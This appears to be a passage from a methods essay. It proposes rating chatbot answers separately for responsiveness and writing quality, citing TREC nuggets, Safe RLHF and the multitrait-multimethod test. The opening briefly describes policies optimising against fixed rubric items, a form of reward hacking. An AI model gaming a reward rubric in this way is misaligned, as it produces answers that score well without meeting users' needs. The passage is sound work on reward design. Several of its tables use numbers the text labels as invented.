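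Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric items at each training step so the policy can't optimise against a fixed list. This may help against a judge's mistakes, but an answer that passes every item will also pass any selection of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training, which could help if it adds the missing item.

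In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that some parts of a rubric score can fall while the total rises. They compare answers on each quality separately, so that a quality with many rubric items doesn't dominate, and use an overall preference signal to find qualities the rubric omits. That signal could catch the useless range of egg times, but depending on its source, it could also bring back a preference for the guide with the neat table.

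## A way to collect the two judgments separately

None of the preference datasets described so far uses separate groups of people to judge whether an answer did what the user asked and how well it reads. Google comes closest with its Needs Met and Page Quality ratings, but raters judging Page Quality have to ignore a query they may already have seen. Researchers have tested most parts of the labelling study proposed below, but not the whole design.

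The study would use 300 ordinary prompts with two chatbot answers each, and 60 prompts with answers that the researchers have deliberately made good in one way and bad in another. Four groups of raters would take part.

| Group | What the raters see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | The request first, then an answer | List what the request asks for, then score the answer |
| General quality | An answer without its request | Score how clear, well organised and apt in tone it is |
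| Overall preference | The request and both answers | Choose the better answer, as in an ordinary dataset |
| Comparison group | The request first, then an answer | List what the request asks for, then give both scores |

The first three groups would judge the ordinary answers. The comparison group would judge only the altered ones, to show what happens when the same person gives both scores.

### Listing what the request asks for

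A rater in the first group reads the prompt before seeing any answer and lists what the user wants, marking each item as essential or merely useful. For the egg question, she might list a boiling time, a runny yolk and an egg from the fridge, all of them essential. She then reads an answer, marks which items it addresses, and scores its overall responsiveness.

TREC introduced a similar method in 2003 for judging answers to open-ended questions. Assessors first list the facts, called nuggets, that an answer might contain. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes Voorhees's original description, in which a nugget is a fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent. Assessors then decide which nuggets are vital, meaning that a good answer must include them, and check each answer against the list.

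*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to systems that search a collection of documents and write an answer from what they find. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, the Atlantic trade in goods and enslaved people. The published sample for this question has four vital nuggets and one less important one. A language model judged that the answer fully covered two of the vital nuggets, partly covered a third and missed the fourth. The main score counts only vital nuggets that an answer fully covers, so on this sample the answer would get 2/4, or 0.5.

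Writing a list should help chatbot raters notice details such as the fridge, since de Langis and colleagues found that raters seldom reread the prompt. A list also shows why two raters disagree. If only one wrote down the fridge, a researcher can see that they read the request differently, as Parry and colleagues could when their assessors imagined different users. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that narrow questions may also improve agreement.

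At TREC in 2024, the assessor who prepared a list also checked the answers against it, so she knew what each item meant. The proposed study keeps that rule, but it doesn't calculate the responsiveness score from the list, because an answer such as "four to twelve minutes" could pass every item. Instead, the rater uses the list as a reminder and judges whether the answer would do what the user wanted.

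TREC's assessors also have relevant documents to consult, whereas a chatbot rater may not know how long a cold egg takes. She could look it up, and if she still isn't sure, she should mark the item "cannot tell" instead of trusting the answer that sounds more confident.

### Judging the writing without the request

Raters in the second group don't know that the user mentioned a fridge, so they can't mark the guide down for overlooking it. Asking them to ignore the request would probably be less effective, as it was with Hosking and colleagues' mismatched answers.

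Hiding the request works only partly, since anyone who reads the guide can guess that the user asked about eggs. It also makes a text harder to judge when its purpose is unclear. Researchers could tell the rater what kind of text she is reading, such as instructions or a short story, without revealing the details. If she still can't judge the tone, she should again choose "cannot tell". The search judges in Golbus and colleagues' study often used a similar option.

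Scoring answers one at a time is slower than comparing them. In *Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008), six experienced assessors judged web pages for 51 queries. They took a median of 6.33 seconds to grade a page on a five-point scale and 2.87 seconds to choose between two pages. Some of the time saved came from having already seen one of the pages, but choosing was still faster than grading when a page was new (3.89 seconds). Assessors also agreed on about 76% of direct choices, compared with 66% of choices worked out from their grades. Carterette and colleagues broke ties at random, and the 66% figure depends on how ties are handled.

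The proposed study uses the slower method of judging each answer separately for responsiveness and general quality, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether both dealt with the fridge or neither did. The third group chooses between two answers without saying how strong its preference is, because Carterette and colleagues found that such labels were unreliable. When one assessor "definitely" preferred a page, another definitely preferred the same page only 13% to 25% of the time.

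### A separate code for refusals

Before scoring a response, raters in the first group would record whether the chatbot answered the whole request, answered only part of it, or refused. They would mark a refusal as such instead of giving it a responsiveness score.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which collects feedback on multimodal prompts, instructs raters in its guide to ignore safety when they judge helpfulness and to give a simple refusal 0 out of 3. A useless answer also gets 0, so a developer who had only the helpfulness score couldn't tell whether the chatbot had declined a dangerous request or failed at a harmless one. With a separate code for refusals, the developer can decide which refusals were justified. The code also makes it possible to keep refusals out of any training step that would treat them as answers to the wrong question, as happened in some of the methods that use mismatched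 answers.

The same rating guide shows how easily length affects a helpfulness score. It tells raters to give highly structured, detailed answers a relatively high score and not to give brief ones high scores. Under those instructions, the six-minute answer would probably lose to the guide even if the rater noticed the fridge. The instructions for the responsiveness group should therefore say that an answer can be complete in one sentence.

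### What separate questions did to agreement

The best evidence that separate questions help raters agree comes from work on safety. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall preference on answers from the same round.

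| Question | Agreement between raters | Approximate kappa, if chance agreement is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Which answer is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Which answer is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |

Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of them when raters answered separate questions and less than 80% when they answered only one. This makes sense for a prompt such as "How to become a serial killer", where the more helpful answer is the more dangerous one. A rater who can give only one label must decide which quality matters more, and another rater may decide differently.

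The gain would probably be smaller for responsiveness and general quality because they conflict less often, and the same answer will usually win on both. Dai and colleagues also counted better structure as part of helpfulness, so their study separated safety from everything else but did not separate responsiveness from polish.

Separate labels seem to help with training as well. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that chatbots trained on separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness did significantly better than those trained on a single preference. The training method also differed, so the separate labels may not account for all of the improvement.

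*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked annotators questions closer to the ones proposed here. Annotators saw a request, a sample of the user's own writing and two generated texts, only one of which imitated the sample. They first said which text better covered the content the user had asked for, then which better matched the user's style, and finally which they would use to write a response. Three people judged each of 396 examples, and the same annotators judged a subset of 129 again a month later.

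| Question | Agreement in the first study | Agreement a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.779 | 0.736 |
| Style | 0.641 | 0.615 |
| Which text to use | 0.400 | 0.385 |

These figures don't establish that people agree more about responsiveness than about style, because they don't correct for chance and "both" was the most common answer to all three questions. Two annotators who chose "both" at random for 88% of examples, and spread their other choices evenly over the remaining three options, would agree on content about 78% of the time. So the 0.779 could be due more to the two texts having nearly the same content than to careful judgment.

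The question about use also gave annotators more ways to disagree. They could say they would combine the texts, use either one or write their own, and people who saw the texts the same way might still choose differently. Even so, the overall question had the lowest agreement in both Jangra and colleagues' study and Dai and colleagues'. We would expect this if people agree more about the separate qualities than about how much each one matters.

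Jangra and colleagues let annotators say that neither text was useful or that they couldn't see a difference in style. The proposed study needs similar options and should report how often raters used them, because high agreement means little when almost everyone chooses the same noncommittal answer.

### Answers that are good in only one way

High agreement among raters can come from a shared halo effect. To find out whether raters are judging two different things, researchers need answers that are responsive but badly written, or well written but unresponsive.

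For each of the 60 extra prompts, they would prepare four versions: one responsive and well written, one responsive but badly written, one well written but unresponsive, and one neither responsive nor well written. Each rater would see only one version, because seeing two would reveal the test's purpose. The average scores for the egg question might look like this, using invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1.

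| Answer | Responsiveness, from the first group | General quality, from the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, clearly written | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Six minutes, badly written | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Room-temperature guide, clearly written | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Room-temperature guide, badly written | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Bad writing lowers the responsiveness score by 0.1 in each case. Some of that drop may be fair, since muddled instructions are harder to follow. But if the badly written six-minute answer scored 0.4, the same as the clearly written guide, the raters would be letting the guide's clear writing make up for its wrong time.

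Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more general test in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). They compared several traits, each measured in several ways. Measurements of the same trait made in different ways should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits made in the same way. If each rater counts as a way of measuring, different raters' scores for the same quality should correlate more strongly than one rater's scores for different qualities.

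This is why the study needs its fourth group, whose members give both scores. The table shows three results that the altered answers could produce. The correlations in it are also invented.

| Scores compared | Raters separate the qualities | Each rater has her own halo effect | Raters share a halo effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness, two raters | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| General quality, two raters | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
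| Responsiveness and general quality, same rater | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Responsiveness and general quality, different raters | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

The first result passes Campbell and Fiske's test, because 0.65 and 0.55 are both well above 0.15. The second fails because each rater's two scores follow her general impression of an answer, so they match each other better than they match her colleague's. Giving the two questions to different people should solve most of this problem.

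The third result also passes, since 0.70 and 0.65 are above 0.45. In the last row, however, one rater's responsiveness score predicts another's quality score, even though the researchers built the answers so that responsiveness and writing quality were unrelated. Using separate groups of raters would only partly fix this. Responsiveness couldn't affect the quality scores if the raters giving them didn't see the request, but the raters judging responsiveness would still see how polished the answers were. The researchers would have to change the instructions, or show that group answers rewritten in plain prose, after checking that the rewriting hadn't changed the content.

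Responsiveness and general quality may actually occur together in ordinary answers, as helpfulness and correctness may in HelpSteer2. Raters may also find it easy to judge the two separately in answers designed to be good on one and poor on the other, but much harder when both answers are fairly good. The researchers should therefore report results for the 300 ordinary prompts separately.

### Turning two scores into one

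To train a chatbot on both scores, a developer has to combine them. In *A systematic review of multidimensional relevance estimation in information retrieval*, Peikos and Pasi (2024) examined 72 studies of search systems with the same problem. The most common solution was a weighted sum. For example, a developer could multiply the responsiveness score by 0.4 and the general quality score by 0.6, then add the results.

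Da Costa Pereira, Dragoni and Pasi (2012), in *Multidimensional Relevance*, used a prioritised rule instead, in which a less important quality counts only to the extent that an answer satisfies the more important one. *Prioritized Multi-Criteria Federated Learning* (2020), which uses the rule to combine models trained on many people's devices, writes it in a form that for two qualities becomes

score = responsiveness + responsiveness × general quality.

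| Answer | Responsiveness | General quality | Weighted sum | Prioritised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.12 + 0.54 = 0.66 | 0.3 + 0.27 = 0.57 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62 | 0.8 + 0.40 = 1.20 |

The weighted sum scores A, the polished answer that mostly misses the request, higher than B, while the prioritised rule scores B higher. The two scales differ (the prioritised score can reach 2), so only the order within each column matters.

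This example makes the weighted sum look a little worse than it is, since it would also rank B higher if responsiveness had a weight above 0.44. More importantly, the two rules differ on an answer that ignores the request completely. With weights of 0.4 for responsiveness and 0.6 for quality, the weighted sum would still give such an answer 0.6 if its prose were perfect, while the prioritised rule would give it 0. Under the prioritised rule, an answer that is more than twice as responsive as another always scores higher, because good writing can at most double a score. When two answers are closer in responsiveness, writing can still change the ranking. An answer with 0.7 for responsiveness and 1 for quality gets 1.4, while one with 0.9 and 0.5 gets 1.35.

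The prioritised rule gives good writing no credit in an answer to the wrong request, which is one side of the question raised earlier. It also works only if raters give a zero to answers that miss everything important. If they give those answers 0.3, polish will still earn them extra credit.

A third option is to set a minimum. Dai and colleagues trained their chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping a measure of harm below a limit. Training increased the penalty for harm when the chatbot exceeded the limit and reduced it when harm was below the limit. They compared this with seven fixed weights for the penalty, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights improved both, but by less than the adjustable penalty did.

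A developer could similarly reward good writing only while responsiveness stays above 0.7, which would rule out A. But Dai and colleagues applied their limit to the average over many answers, so one very responsive answer could make up for another that missed the request. Harm also has a more natural boundary than responsiveness, since raters can label an answer safe or unsafe. For responsiveness, the closest equivalent would be to require that an answer address every essential item on the rater's list.

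The third group's choices could help set the weights. Peikos and Pasi describe a 2012 study of local search that used people's preferences between documents to learn how to combine several relevance scores. The same method would show how much raters care about responsiveness and writing, but it would also copy any tendency they have to overlook the fridge. A developer might reasonably give responsiveness more weight than the raters did. Refusals should stay outside all three rules, because a justified refusal would otherwise get a very low score.

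### Cost, artificial judgments and requests about style

The full design takes a lot of rater time. Suppose a list or an overall choice takes two minutes and a single score takes one. An ordinary preference from three raters then takes 6 minutes per prompt. Separate judgments add 6 minutes for the lists and 12 for the scores, which brings the total to 24 minutes, four times as long.

Developers don't need to do this much extra work for every prompt, and few would. For the 300 ordinary prompts, it would take 90 hours. The altered answers would take another 96 hours if three people from each scoring group judged every version. Collecting 40,000 ordinary preferences at the same rate would take 4,000 hours, so the study would add just under 5% to that time, plus the time needed to write the altered answers. This estimate is optimistic for specialist subjects. TREC's assessors needed about 2.5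 hours to write the nuggets for one topic by hand because they had to read the relevant documents.

Another objection is that the judgments are artificial. Users know the question when they read a chatbot's answer, and they don't usually score the answer before deciding whether they like it. A rater may have no settled opinion about general quality until a researcher asks for one. Researchers could partly check this by fitting a combination of the two scores to some of the overall preferences and seeing how well it predicts the rest. If it predicted them poorly, the scores would be missing something that people care about, though good predictions wouldn't prove that people make the two judgments naturally.

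Requests about style are the hardest case. If a user asks for a deliberately terrible opening line for a novel, a rater who doesn't see the request will mark down the answer the user wanted. The first group should therefore put any requested style on its lists. When writing is the whole task, as with a wedding toast, the researchers should exclude the prompt from the correlation test and from any training that uses the general quality score.

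Jangra and colleagues' study suggests that style requests will also produce more disagreement. For the style question, annotators judged whether a text matched the user's own writing, which is a judgment about responsiveness to a request for a particular style. They agreed on this less than on content, though the common "both" answers make the size of the difference uncertain.

### When one label is enough

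A developer may learn from the 300 prompts that she doesn't need two scores. If nearly every answer gets full marks for responsiveness, she can learn what she still needs to know about the writing from ordinary preferences. If the scores fail Campbell and Fiske's test even after better instructions, the second score adds cost but little information. One label also makes sense when a program can check whether an answer is right and the developer wants people's opinions only on how it reads.

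A single label is riskier when requests have several conditions and chatbots often miss one of them. The developer should check especially whether the third group tends to choose a polished answer over a more responsive one.

### What AI raters change

AI raters could greatly reduce the time needed to make the lists. When TREC's assessors edited nuggets drafted by a language model, the work took about an hour per topic instead of 2.5 hours. Pradeep and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o could replace the assessors altogether, using 45 sets of answers from participating systems.

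| What the language model did | Correlation of system rankings with assessors' | Average correlation on single topics |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the nuggets and checked the answers (assessors edited their own nuggets from AI drafts) | 0.887 | 0.490 |
| Only checked the answers, using the assessors' edited nuggets | Also strong | 0.662 |

These are Kendall correlations, based on the share of vital nuggets that each answer fully covered. The correlations in the first column would be good enough for comparing chatbots. The fully automatic method was much weaker on single topics, which matter more for reward models, so people should probably keep control of the nugget lists even if a model checks the answers against them.

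Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the AI drafts may also have anchored the assessors who edited them. Agreement on system rankings fell to 0.727 when assessors wrote nuggets from scratch, partly because there were fewer topics. In the proposed study, raters would write their own lists first and then see whether a language model had found anything they missed.

A language model can also judge general quality without seeing the request, because a developer can leave the request out of its input. But its judgments of writing may differ from people's. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, then asked language models to write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. The models used more explicit reasoning when asked for higher engagement. Among the collected answers, higher engagement was associated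 more with emotional appeal and memorable expression, and with slightly less explicit reasoning. These results are only a warning about how models might grade, because votes on a website don't measure good writing and the study mainly examined how models write.

Developers can run Campbell and Fiske's test on AI raters too, but they shouldn't count repeated scores from one model as scores from different raters. The test should include people and models from several developers, since models trained on similar data may all prefer the guide with the neat table.
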